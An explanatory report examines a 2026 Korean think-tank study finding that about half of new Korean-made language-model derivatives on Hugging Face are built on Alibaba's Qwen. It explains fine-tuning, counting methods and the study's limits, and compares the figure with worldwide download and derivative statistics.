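# How far South Korean AI models are built on Chinese technology: the October 2026 Rockbridge Network Korea study

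## The report and the terms needed to read it

Between January and August 2026, South Korean accounts on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models, published 1,845 new language models adapted from existing ones. Of these, 49.3 percent were adapted from a Chinese model, nearly always one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Another 35.9 percent were adapted from American models and 14.9 percent from Korean ones.

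Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, did the count. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published it on 16 October 2026 in a report titled "중국 인공지능은 한국에서 어떻게 쓰이고 있는가" (How Chinese AI is being used in Korea). Choi presented the Hugging Face count alongside data on chatbot app use, a survey of 102 small and medium-sized companies, a search of code that programmers have shared publicly on GitHub, and a comparison of model prices.

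This report takes Choi's figures from press accounts. The fullest is *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*, in Korean, by the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026). Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reported much of the same material in English a day later. The accounts agree on the numbers but are less precise about what Choi counted. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reported the count under a headline about services, although the article concerns models on Hugging Face, which, unlike services with customers, may have no users.

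### The publisher

Rockbridge Network Korea is the Korean arm of the Rockbridge Network, an American coalition of political donors close to President Donald Trump. JD Vance, now the US vice-president, and the conservative columnist Christopher Buskirk founded the American network in 2019, and Donald Trump Jr. is active in it. The Korea Herald, which called the Korean arm Rockbridge Korea, reported on its founding assembly in Seoul. The assembly chose Kim Hae-young, a lawyer and former lawmaker for the Democratic Party of Korea, as chair.

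The board at launch included former prime minister Kim Boo-kyum and former finance minister Bahk Jae-wan, once political opponents from different parties. It also included Richard Tsai, who chairs Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings, and Park Byung-eun, who heads 1789 Partners, an investment firm with ties to Rockbridge's American leadership. Chung Yong-jin, chair of the Korean retail group Shinsegae, also joined. He pledged his own money towards running costs and said he would do all he could to strengthen the alliance with the United States. The founders planned to work on foreign policy, trade and industrial strategy.

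A body with that purpose has an obvious interest in finding that Korean software is built on Chinese models, which is a reason to check the method but not evidence that the result is wrong. Choi also published some findings that would not suit someone who only wanted to raise an alarm. For example, 이 reported that none of Korea's ten most popular chatbot apps in July was a Chinese service.

People with the opposite interest have also welcomed the number. *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, repeated it and quoted a Shenzhen researcher, Liu Shaoshan, who took it as a sign of China's growing strength among the world's developers. The article relays the Korean press, so it is not an independent check. An outsider could try to check the number with a recount, because uploads to Hugging Face are mostly public. The difficulty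 would be deciding which accounts are Korean, since the platform does not record nationality. Choi had to make that decision too, and "Korea-linked account" below means an account that his study classed as Korean.

### How a Korean developer adapts Qwen

Suppose a developer in Daejeon wants a chatbot for a small online bookshop. It should answer questions about deliveries and returns in polite Korean, according to the shop's own rules. The developer would follow the usual steps to build it.

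A foundation model is a large model that its maker has trained from scratch on broad data and that others can adapt to their own purposes. Training from scratch is the expensive part. A language model handles text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right token would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can produce fluent text. Anyone who has its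 weights can run the model and change it.

Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models, so the developer downloads them from Hugging Face. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

She then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Her data might be five thousand customer questions, each with a good answer in Korean. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure and measure of error as Alibaba's original training, but it starts from Alibaba's finished weights and takes hours instead of weeks or months.

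Many developers reduce the work of fine-tuning further by leaving the downloaded weights unchanged and training only a correction to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation. The weights are stored in large grids. For example, a grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W. With so few numbers to train, a student with one machine can fine-tune a model in a weekend. This partly explains how Korean accounts could publish 1,845 adapted models in eight months.

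Finally, she uploads the result to Hugging Face under her own account, on a page that lists the Qwen model as its base model, meaning the model she started from. Her upload is a derivative, which is any model made by further training, compressing, merging or otherwise altering a base model. She could compress hers by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which would shrink the file from 16 gigabytes to about 4. She could merge it by averaging its weights with those of another developer's fine-tune of the same Qwen model. If she also uploaded the compressed copy, Hugging Face would hold two derivatives for the bookshop's one chatbot.

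A model is a "base" only in relation to the models fine-tuned from it. If a record shop in Busan fine-tuned the bookshop model for its own customers, the bookshop model would become the base model of the new derivative, but the foundation model of both would still be Qwen.

A Korean developer made the bookshop model from Korean text for a Korean shop, but nearly all of its ability, including most of its command of Korean, comes from a training run that Alibaba designed and paid for. The model can therefore be accurately described both as Korean and as built on Chinese technology. The 49.3 percent figure refers to the second description.

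### Open-weight and closed families

All of this depends on being able to download a model's weights. Anyone can do so with an open-weight family such as Qwen, under the licence its maker sets. Other open-weight families include Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, from the United States, and two from Korea, EXAONE from LG AI Research and Kanana from the internet company Kakao. Lee contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers do not release the weights, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

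The contrast greatly affects what Choi could count. Nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights, so nobody else can alter them and upload the result. Some makers of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the altered weights stay on the maker's machines. The American 35.9 percent therefore consists of derivatives of open-weight families such as Gemma and Llama. A Korean start-up that ran its entire business on GPT would not appear in the count, however many customers it had. Half of the new derivatives on Hugging Face is very different from half of the AI in use in Korea, and the difference probably makes American technology look less important there than it is.

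Companies give away models that cost a great deal to train because they hope others will build on them. Korean firms have recently been releasing models for free download and commercial use because each wants to gain influence by having developers around the world adopt its model, according to 이 (2026), in *中 독주 ‘공짜AI’ 경쟁… K테크 틈새 파고든다 [AI경쟁 격화]*. On 21 October the official Hugging Face accounts of SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver, Kakao and the start-up Upstage held a total of 187 models. Alibaba is much further along. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an analysis of China's open-weight developers by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), places Alibaba's Qwen among the models that programmers worldwide already use widely. Choi's count can therefore be read as a rough measure of how well each company's free models have attracted Korean developers.

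The developer in Daejeon can run and change an open model's weights, but she generally cannot inspect the data used to train it. Industry officials told Lee that this opacity could make it hard for companies to meet strict rules on safety and compliance. A model's licence can also restrict where it may be used. On 3 December, 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로* checked the terms of open-weight models from the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, and some of them left South Korea off the list of permitted places. A Korean developer may be able to download such a model without having permission to use it.

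### Self-hosting and the API

One way for the bookshop to run its chatbot is self-hosting, which means running the downloaded weights on its own machines. Those machines take each customer's question and return the answer, so Alibaba receives neither. Alibaba also can't switch the model off, because the shop has its own copy.

The other way to use a model is through an API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The shop would pay by the token instead of downloading the model. Outside programmers can use closed models only through an API, offered by the maker or a cloud company that works with it. Qwen is available both ways because Alibaba sells cloud computing as well as developing models. If the shop used Alibaba's API, each customer's message would go to Alibaba's servers, and the shop would have to accept any later changes to the price,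 the terms or the model.

"Uses Qwen" can therefore mean either calling the model through an API or hosting it oneself, and a concern about one may have little to do with the other. Data leakage, the objection that companies in Choi's survey raised most often, is mainly a concern about the API. Self-hosting prevents leakage through the API, but it doesn't settle how the model itself behaves, and a careless company can still leak data from its own machines.

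The bookshop example also shows that uploading a model, using it in a product and depending on its supplier are different things. When the developer publishes her model, the number of Korean derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face rises by one. The count stays the same even if the shop decides against a chatbot and nobody runs the model again. This must happen often, since an industry official told Lee that the spread of Chinese open-weight models partly reflects their use in "lightweight experiments". If the shop does install the chatbot, a Korean product uses a Chinese model, but the count still doesn't change. Liu, the researcher whom 李 and 唐 quoted, likewise said the share does not mean that nearly half of Korean firms have put Chinese AI into their commercial systems.

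The shop's dependence is how much it would lose if Alibaba changed course. A shop that hosts its own copy of Qwen and has kept the five thousand questions and answers could fine-tune EXAONE on them and switch within days, perhaps with some loss of quality. A shop that has built its ordering system around Alibaba's cloud, or that needs every new Qwen release to keep up with its competitors, would find it much harder to leave, though its model could look exactly the same on Hugging Face.

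## The count of Korean models on Hugging Face

Choi calculated the 49.3 percent figure by identifying Korean accounts on Hugging Face, listing the language models they had published, and tracing each model to a base and a country. 이 reported that the search found 1,993 accounts, which had published 7,939 models. Of those, 1,845 were new between January and August 2026 and 6,094 were older. The widely quoted percentages are shares of the 1,845 new models.

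### Which accounts and which models

A Hugging Face account has a username and, if its owner wishes, a real name, a short biography, links to other sites and membership of organisations. To judge whether the owner is Korean, a researcher can also look at the language of the account's model descriptions or the language tags that uploaders attach to their models. Neither 이 nor Lee explains which of these clues Choi used. Writing in English, Moon called the accounts "Korea-linked" and Lee called them "Korea-based". A Korean doctoral student in California would fit only Moon's description.

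The result could depend on how Korean developers are identified. A search for model descriptions in Korean would miss Korean developers who write theirs in English, and would include foreigners who tune models to speak Korean. Developers who write in Korean for Korean users might also be more likely to start from a Korean model such as EXAONE, so the search could overstate the share of models built on Korean ones. Corporate accounts are easier to identify because companies such as LG AI Research and Kakao publish under their own names.

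Choi counted only generative language models, which write text. The count excludes image generators, speech recognition models and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Developers also adapt and share these kinds of models on Hugging Face, and the Chinese share among them could be higher or lower than 49.3 percent.

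The count also covers only derivatives. A new EXAONE that LG AI Research trains from scratch has no base model, so it is not among the 1,845. The Korean 14.9 percent therefore includes models adapted from EXAONE, Kanana and other Korean models, but not the Korean foundation models themselves. Including those would not change the overall result much. Even if all 187 models on the official accounts of Korea's leading developers were new foundation models, which they certainly were not, adding them would raise the Korean share only to 22.7 percent and lower the Chinese share to 44.7 percent.

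### How a model gets a base and a country

Each model's page on Hugging Face has a block of descriptive data that the uploader can fill in, and one of its fields is called "base_model". The bookshop developer in Daejeon would enter the name of the Qwen model she downloaded. Hugging Face then links the two pages, so that a visitor to the Qwen page can find her model among those descended from it. The platform sorts these links into four relations:

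- A **fine-tune** is a complete set of weights that further training has changed.
- An **adapter** holds only a correction to the weights, such as the two thin grids A and B from low-rank adaptation. Anyone who wants to run it needs the original model as well.
- A **quantized** model is a compressed copy.
- A **merge** combines two or more models, and the uploader can list them all as bases.

Hugging Face tries to infer the relation from the uploaded files, and the uploader can correct it. The same training can result in different relations, depending on what the developer uploads. If she uploads only A and B, she has published an adapter, but if she adds BA to W and uploads the resulting weights, she has published a fine-tune that behaves the same way.

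The field is the obvious place to look for a model's base, but it is optional and Hugging Face does not verify the entries. Some training software fills it in automatically. Developers who use other tools may leave it blank or enter the name of a folder on their own computer, which is no use to anyone else. The researcher then has to rely on the model's name, description or configuration file. The configuration file records the architecture, meaning how the model arranges its weights and calculations, which usually points to a family. It can mislead, though, because some companies have trained their own models from scratch using Llama's published architecture. The study does not report which of these methods Choi relied on, or what happened to models whose base nobody could identify.

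The count also depends on how far back a researcher traces each model. The field normally names a model's immediate parent. The record shop in Busan fine-tuned the bookshop's chatbot, so its model's parent is a model from Daejeon. A researcher who stopped there would count the record shop's model as Korean-based, while one who went back another generation would reach Qwen and count it as Chinese-based. Moon described the count as one of foundation models, which suggests that Choi traced each model back to the start, but Moon did not describe the procedure.

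Some Korean models build on both Chinese and American work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its much larger R1 model. A researcher could reasonably count a Korean fine-tune of one of the Llama versions as Chinese-based, because DeepSeek made its parent model, or as American-based, because Llama is American. The choice has little effect on the totals, because Choi found only 19 new models built on DeepSeek. Counting all 19 as American-based would still leave Chinese-based models more than 200 ahead.

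### The results by family

Press accounts give exact numbers for four families: Qwen, DeepSeek, EXAONE and Kanana. The remaining numbers in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Country of base | Family and maker | New derivatives, Jan–Aug 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen (Alibaba) | 864 | 46.8% |
| China | DeepSeek | 19 | 1.0% |
| China | All others | 26 | 1.4% |
| **China** | **Total** | **909** | **49.3%** |
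| United States | Gemma (Google) | about 271 | 14.7% |
| United States | Llama (Meta) | about 255 | 13.8% |
| United States | All others | about 136 | 7.4% |
| **United States** | **Total** | **662** | **35.9%** |
| South Korea | EXAONE (LG AI Research) | 171 | 9.3% |
| South Korea | Kanana (Kakao) | 49 | 2.7% |
| South Korea | All others | 54 | 2.9% |
| **South Korea** | **Total** | **274** | **14.9%** |

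The exact country totals can be worked out from the rounded percentages that reporters gave. A share that rounds to 49.3 percent lies between 49.25 and 49.35 percent, which means 909 or 910 of the 1,845 models are Chinese-based. By the same method, 662 or 663 are American-based and 274 or 275 are Korean. Only the lower counts fit, because 909, 662 and 274 already add up to 1,845. Chinese-based models therefore outnumber American-based ones by 247, but they are just short of a majority because the American and Korean totals add up to 936.

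The same arithmetic implies that no model had a base that was unknown or from a fourth country. It would be surprising if nobody in Korea had uploaded a Mistral derivative in eight months, since the French company has published open-weight models since 2023 and developers around the world have adapted them. It would be even more surprising if all 1,845 uploads had included enough information to identify the base. Choi most likely removed models with other or unknown bases before calculating the shares, so 1,845 is probably the number of new derivatives with a known Chinese, American or Korean base.

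How much this matters depends on how many models were left out. Suppose, for illustration, that there were another 400 whose base Choi could not establish. If none of them were built on Chinese models, the Chinese share of all 2,245 would be 40.5 percent, and if all were, it would be 58.3 percent. The reports give no number for such cases, so a reader can't tell whether the real range is that wide or only a point or two.

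Qwen accounts for 95 percent of the Chinese total. Models from all other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, were the basis for 45 new Korean derivatives, fewer than Kakao's Kanana alone. DeepSeek is well known in Korea, as 이 pointed out, so its 19 derivatives also show that name recognition is a poor predictor of what developers build on. The count is evidence that one company's models are popular in Korea, not that there is broad demand for Chinese models in general.

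Korean models built on American ones are spread more evenly across families. Gemma and Llama are within a percentage point of each other, and other American models make up about a fifth of the American total. Moon ranked EXAONE fourth overall and Kanana sixth but did not name the fifth-placed family, which must have between 49 and 171 derivatives. It cannot be Chinese, because only 26 Chinese-based models are built on anything other than Qwen or DeepSeek.

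### Copies and prolific uploaders

이 described the models in the count as ones developers had trained further or improved for a particular purpose. Fine-tunes and adapters clearly fit that description. A compressed copy involves no further training, although shrinking a model until it runs on a laptop arguably improves it for a particular purpose. Neither 이 nor Lee makes clear whether the 1,845 models include compressed copies.

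Whether the count includes copies matters because they are so easy to make. If the bookshop developer isn't sure how large a model she needs, she might fine-tune six sizes of Qwen on the same five thousand customer questions. For each size, she might upload the adapter, the complete fine-tuned model, and compressed copies with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. She would then have published 24 models from one set of data, and 12 of them would still count if Choi excluded compressed copies.

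Duplicates distort the percentages only if they are more common in some families than in others. If a third of the uploads in every family were compressed copies, removing them would leave the Chinese share at 49.3 percent. But if compressed copies made up 30 percent of Chinese-based uploads and 10 percent of the rest, removing them would leave about 636 Chinese-based models and 596 American-based ones, reducing the Chinese lead from 247 to 40.

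Qwen's lead may partly reflect more uploads per project, as well as more projects. According to 이, Choi's report credited Qwen with a wide choice of sizes, from small models to very large ones. A developer who wants to compare sizes can therefore publish more versions of one project with Qwen than with a family that comes in only two or three sizes.

A few prolific uploaders may also account for much of the total. A share of uploads gives someone who publishes fifty models fifty times the weight of someone who publishes one. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *韩国的“自主 AI”，绕不开中国模型*, reported that 164 accounts published the 864 Qwen derivatives. The Korean coverage by 이, Lee and 김 does not include this number, so it should be treated as unconfirmed, and the calculations that follow hold only if it is right.

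On that figure, the 164 accounts published an average of 5.3 Qwen derivatives each in eight months. The average across all 1,993 accounts was 4.0 models over the whole study period. People who build on Qwen thus seem unusually active, or at least unusually ready to publish what they make.

The 164 accounts are 8 percent of the 1,993 that Choi identified, but this understates Qwen's reach because many of the 1,993 published nothing new this year. The 981 new models with other bases came from at most 981 accounts. At most 1,145 accounts therefore published new models between January and August, and at least 14 percent of them published a Qwen derivative. The real proportion is probably much higher, because people who build on Gemma or EXAONE also publish more than one model each. If accounts using other bases also averaged 5.3 models, and no account used both Qwen and another base, there would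 be about 186 such accounts. Qwen's share of accounts would then be 47 percent, the same as its share of models.

A few very large contributors could distort the count. If ten of the 164 accounts each ran an experiment like the one with six sizes of Qwen and uploaded 24 models, those ten would account for 240 derivatives. The other 154 accounts would have published about four each, so the averages would not look unusual. If each of the ten experiments counted once, the Chinese total would drop to 679 out of 1,615, or 42.0 percent, against 41.0 percent for American-based models, and the lead would shrink to 17 models.

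This distribution is invented, and there may be equally prolific uploaders who work with Llama or Gemma, whose removal would widen the gap again. Someone with Choi's data could easily check this by counting the accounts that published at least one derivative of each family and reporting that number next to the number of models. Until then, it is much safer to say that Qwen is the most common base for new Korean derivatives than to draw conclusions from the exact gap between China and the United States. Qwen has more than three times as many derivatives as Gemma, so it would still be well ahead after a correction for ten prolific accounts.

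### Changes since 2023

Chinese models were the base of 1.2 percent of new Korean derivatives in 2023, 7.2 percent in 2024 and 22.0 percent in 2025, according to 이. The American share fell from 79.5 percent in 2023 to 35.9 percent in 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) took the American figures from The Chosun Daily, and they match those of 이 and Moon. All these reporters drew on Choi's study, so their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly.

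The starting point is low because Alibaba did not release the first Qwen weights until August 2023, so Korean developers had no Qwen to adapt for most of that year. Meta had already released the original Llama in February and a version free for most commercial uses in July.

If all the base models in 2023 were also Chinese, American or Korean, Korean models were the base of the remaining 19.3 percent that year. Their share would then have fallen by a little over 4 points since, while American models, chiefly Llama, have lost almost 44 points and Chinese models have gained 48. But some of the 19.3 percent may have been built on models from other countries, in which case Korean models have lost less or even gained.

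Korean developers may be adapting as many American models as ever while adding a large number of Chinese ones, since the American share can fall without the number falling. Korean accounts published 662 derivatives of American models in eight months of 2026, or about 83 a month. The press accounts do not include the 2023 total needed to compare this with the 2023 rate. If Korean accounts published fewer than about 1,250 derivatives in 2023, the monthly number built on American models has risen since then, even though the American share has more than halved. That is quite possible, because the 6,094 older models average roughly 2,030 a year for 2023 to 2025, and 2023 may well have had the fewest of the three years.

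The number of Chinese-based models, by contrast, has clearly risen over the long term. Even if all 6,094 older models dated from 2023, 1.2 percent of them would be only 73, compared with 909 Chinese-based models in the first eight months of 2026. Copies and prolific uploaders could not plausibly explain the rise in share from 1.2 percent to nearly half, either. Even the 42 percent left in the example with ten large accounts would be almost twice the published share for 2025, though a fair comparison would require the same correction to the 2025 data.

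Chinese-based models make up a much larger share of new Korean models than of all the models that Korean accounts have published. The overall share would be highest if all 6,094 older models dated from 2025, when 22.0 percent were Chinese-based. In that case, 1,341 older models would be Chinese-based, and adding the 909 new ones gives 2,250 out of 7,939, or 28 percent. The true figure must be lower, since some of the older models date from 2023 and 2024. At least seven in ten of the Korean derivatives in the study therefore have an American or Korean base. Many of the older models are probably out of use, so the share among new models is a better guide to what developers choose now, but it is wrong to say that half of all Korean AI models are Chinese-based.

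The 2026 figure covers eight months, while the others cover whole years. If the Chinese share rose steadily during 2025, it was already well above 22 percent by December, and the jump to 49.3 percent was less sudden than it looks in the yearly figures. The earlier years may also be incomplete, because people delete old models or make them private, and data collected in 2026 includes only those still public. Chinese-based models from 2023 were so rare that deletions are unlikely to have hidden many, but the American share for that year could be off by several points in either direction.

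The Chinese share has more than doubled every year. It can't do so again, because more than doubling from 49.3 percent would leave less than 1.4 percent for Gemma, Llama and every Korean model combined. Four data points are too few to show how the growth will slow, so any forecast for 2027 has to rest on an assumption about it.

### From uploads to use

Analysts have drawn larger conclusions from the count. The Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing told Ma that Chinese open-weight models had become starting points for many developers, which made it easier to move from prototypes to deployment. Kim Hyun-ju, who heads the AI division of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, told 김 that Chinese models were already established as the foundation for development work. The count supports both claims about starting points, but not Chen's claim about deployment.

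Some of the uploads surely serve practical work, since the industry official Lee quoted on experiments also mentioned day-to-day development. The count doesn't separate these from the rest, because a student's weekend exercise and a model that answers ten thousand customers a day each count as one upload.

The count also misses much real use, because companies can keep their models private on Hugging Face or never upload them. They may do so because a fine-tuned model sets their product apart from competitors', or because it can sometimes reproduce passages from the customer records used to train it. The models that matter most to Korean business are therefore among the least likely to appear in the 1,845. These models could be built mostly on Qwen, as the public ones are, or companies could be more cautious about Chinese technology than students and hobbyists because they have more to lose.

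The count also excludes anyone who uses a model without modifying it. Many businesses don't need to fine-tune, so they download Qwen or Gemma, write instructions for it, and give it access to their documents. Such a company builds its product around a foreign model without creating a derivative. If Qwen's Korean is good enough that fewer people feel the need to improve it, the number of Qwen derivatives could even fall.

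Downloads measure use somewhat better than uploads do, and they can give a very different impression. 이 (2026), in *글로벌 오픈모델 다운로드, 한국 비중 0.4%뿐*, reported an analysis by the Korean AI company VIDRAFT, which found that Chinese and American models together received 85.5 percent of open-model downloads worldwide, while Korean models received 0.4 percent. Choi found that Korean models had a much higher share, 14.9 percent, as bases for derivatives in Korea. The figures can differ this much because Choi looked only at Korean accounts, while VIDRAFT looked at the whole world. Korean models may be used modestly in Korea and hardly at all abroad.

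Download counts are also a flawed measure. An automated test may download the same model hundreds of times in a week, while a company can download a model once and serve customers from that copy for a year.

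## The same kind of count for the rest of the world

Developers worldwide who adapt open-weight language models choose Chinese ones at least as often as Korean developers do, and they began doing so earlier, so Korea is not unusually reliant on Chinese models. The best evidence is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which found that 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese models. Other worldwide statistics for the Chinese share range from 17 to 73 percent, mostly because they count different things.

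### Hugging Face's own totals

In a report on platform activity dated 14 August 2026, which Constellation Research quoted, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as for Llama alone. Google's models had 82,506. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

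If that rate continued through August, developers worldwide published between 44,000 and 51,000 new Qwen derivatives in the period Choi studied, and his 864 Korean ones were about 2 percent of them. The comparison is rough because Hugging Face's total covers more kinds of upload than Choi's. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, developers had published 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format used mostly to run compressed models on ordinary computers. If these are all among the 151,448, they make up 19 percent. Removing the same proportion from Choi's 864 would leave about 700, still far more than Gemma's 271.

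Alibaba claims twice as many Qwen derivatives as Hugging Face counted. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported a company statement that Qwen had more than 300,000. A looser definition could explain much of the difference. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models descended from the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model whose uploader tagged it with Qwen's name.

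The spring report, dated 17 March, is also the source of another common statistic, that Chinese models received 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of the report by the aggregator daily.dev, includes the American share usually quoted with it, 36.5 percent, and dates both shares to the year from February 2025 to February 2026. These are shares of downloads, so they can't be compared directly with Choi's shares of derivatives.

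### Derivatives, downloads and tokens

The bookshop developer in Daejeon adds at least one to the download count when she downloads Qwen, and one to the derivative count when she uploads her own model. Once her chatbot is answering customers, it may process millions of tokens a month without changing either count.

Token counts are the closest of the three measures to actual use, but outsiders can't count the tokens a company processes on its own machines. Public token statistics come from intermediaries, chiefly OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand used its data on the ten most-used open models each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

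Qwen leads in derivatives and downloads, but DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens in January, at 31.1 percent. The phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 percent, almost all of it from a model it had released in December. The order differs because Qwen comes in many small sizes, which a student can download and fine-tune at home, while DeepSeek is known for a few very large models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up about forty times as much space as the bookshop's model, so most programmers pay someone else to run it. DeepSeek received 47 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked for models with more than 250 billion weights, and Qwen received 44 percent for models with fewer than 10 billion.

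Choi's count of 19 new DeepSeek derivatives is therefore poor evidence of how much Koreans use DeepSeek, since they could be sending it millions of requests through an API without uploading a derivative. Llama, by contrast, fell from 37.4 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to zero by August, yet 11 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 still had a Meta model as their base. Developers evidently keep adapting a familiar model after paying customers have moved to others.

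However, OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using its data for *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it. They objected that OpenRouter offers a limited selection of models to a limited set of users, and that its statistics favour models that aren't available through an API elsewhere.

Longpre and colleagues preferred downloads, but only after heavy filtering. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated tests. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, so they could count each user at most once a day. They left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. For example, one popular program for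 running language models downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code.

For models released between August 2024 and August 2025, this method gave China 17.1 percent of downloads and the United States 15.8 percent. Both shares are low partly because Longpre and colleagues credited each download to whoever had uploaded the model. Unaffiliated individuals received 33.8 percent, and international or online communities another 23.8 percent. The largest developer on their list was the LM Studio community, which repackages other people's models for use on personal computers. A download of its compressed copy of Qwen counted towards online communities, not China. By the same rule, a download of the bookshop's chatbot would not count as Chinese, although Choi would class it as Chinese-based.

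The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributed very different figures to the same study: 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. They probably come from the study's public dashboard, which uses public download totals that include repeat downloads by the same user. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same dashboard when they reported a Chinese share of over 45 percent for 2025. China leads in both sets of figures, by 16.3 percentage points in The Decoder's and by 1.3 in the other.

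Raw download totals are even less reliable. Ma reported a Chinese ministry's claim that China's open models had passed 10 billion downloads by July 2026. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of models from all countries combined from June 2020 to August 2025. Downloads have grown quickly since then, but different counting rules probably account for much of the gap.

A share of all downloads is also a poor guide to language models in particular. In the sample Friedman analysed in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, models that generate text received only 17.6 percent of downloads, and models for tasks such as search and ranking received more. Choi counted only models that generate text, so a download share for the whole platform, even if measured perfectly, would cover a different set of models.

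### The closest match to the Korean count

Lambert and Brand's derivative count is the closest to Choi's. They followed about 1,500 prominent language models and used the "base_model" field to find new models built on them. Like Choi, they excluded image generators and embedding models, and they assigned each base to the country where its maker is headquartered.

Their rules were stricter than Choi's appear to have been. They dropped any derivative with five or fewer downloads and any copy repackaged in GGUF or a similar format called MLX. They also counted a derivative only if the base it named was on their list. They would therefore exclude the record shop's chatbot in Busan, because its immediate parent is the bookshop's model, whereas Choi may have traced it back to Qwen.

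| Source | What it measures | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi | New derivatives from Korean accounts | Jan–Aug 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives worldwide | Feb 2026 | 70% | about 26% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | Nov 2023–Mar 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | Downloads on the platform | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
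| Longpre and colleagues | Filtered downloads of models released in the period | Aug 2024–Aug 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The gap between 70 and 49.3 percent exaggerates the difference between Korea and the rest of the world. Lambert and Brand sorted base models into American, Chinese and European ones, with no category for Korean models such as EXAONE, while Choi's results have no European category. The fairest comparison counts only derivatives of Chinese and American models. In Korea, 909 of 1,571 such derivatives, or 58 percent, were based on Chinese models. Worldwide, the Chinese share in February was 70 of 96 percentage points, or 73 percent.

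Korea is still 15 points lower, but February was unusual because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and developers tend to rush to adapt a new model. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share of new derivatives at 40 percent or more from May 2025 to March 2026, with 69 percent in February. Qwen's share in Korea was 46.8 percent, or 55 percent without the Korean-based models, and both figures fall within that range.

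The ratio of Qwen to Llama derivatives also suggests that Korea is not above the world level. Choi found 3.4 new Qwen derivatives for every new Llama one. Hugging Face's worldwide ratio was 4.7, even though its total includes derivatives from the years when Llama was far more popular than Qwen. The worldwide ratio among new models alone is probably higher.

Korean developers also seem to have turned to Chinese models later. In Choi's count, the Chinese share for 2025 was 22.0 percent. Even if Korean accounts had published no Chinese-based models before May and had spread their uploads evenly over the year, the share for May to December would have been only 33 percent. Worldwide, Qwen alone had at least 40 percent in those months. Korean base models may explain some of the difference, since Hugging Face found that people generally use models most in the region where they were developed.

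The Korean share is therefore near the world level or somewhat below it. A firmer ranking would require applying the same rules to both groups over the same eight months. The steep rise Choi found, from 1.2 percent in 2023, looks like part of a worldwide shift, so it doesn't need an explanation specific to Korea, such as its trade with China.

### Companies in the United States

The evidence from other countries is a set of cases rather than national shares. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees began their investigation in April and examined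 three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) noted, so the report can't show what share of American companies use Chinese models.

Chinese models are doing commercial work on a scale that a count of uploads can't measure. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

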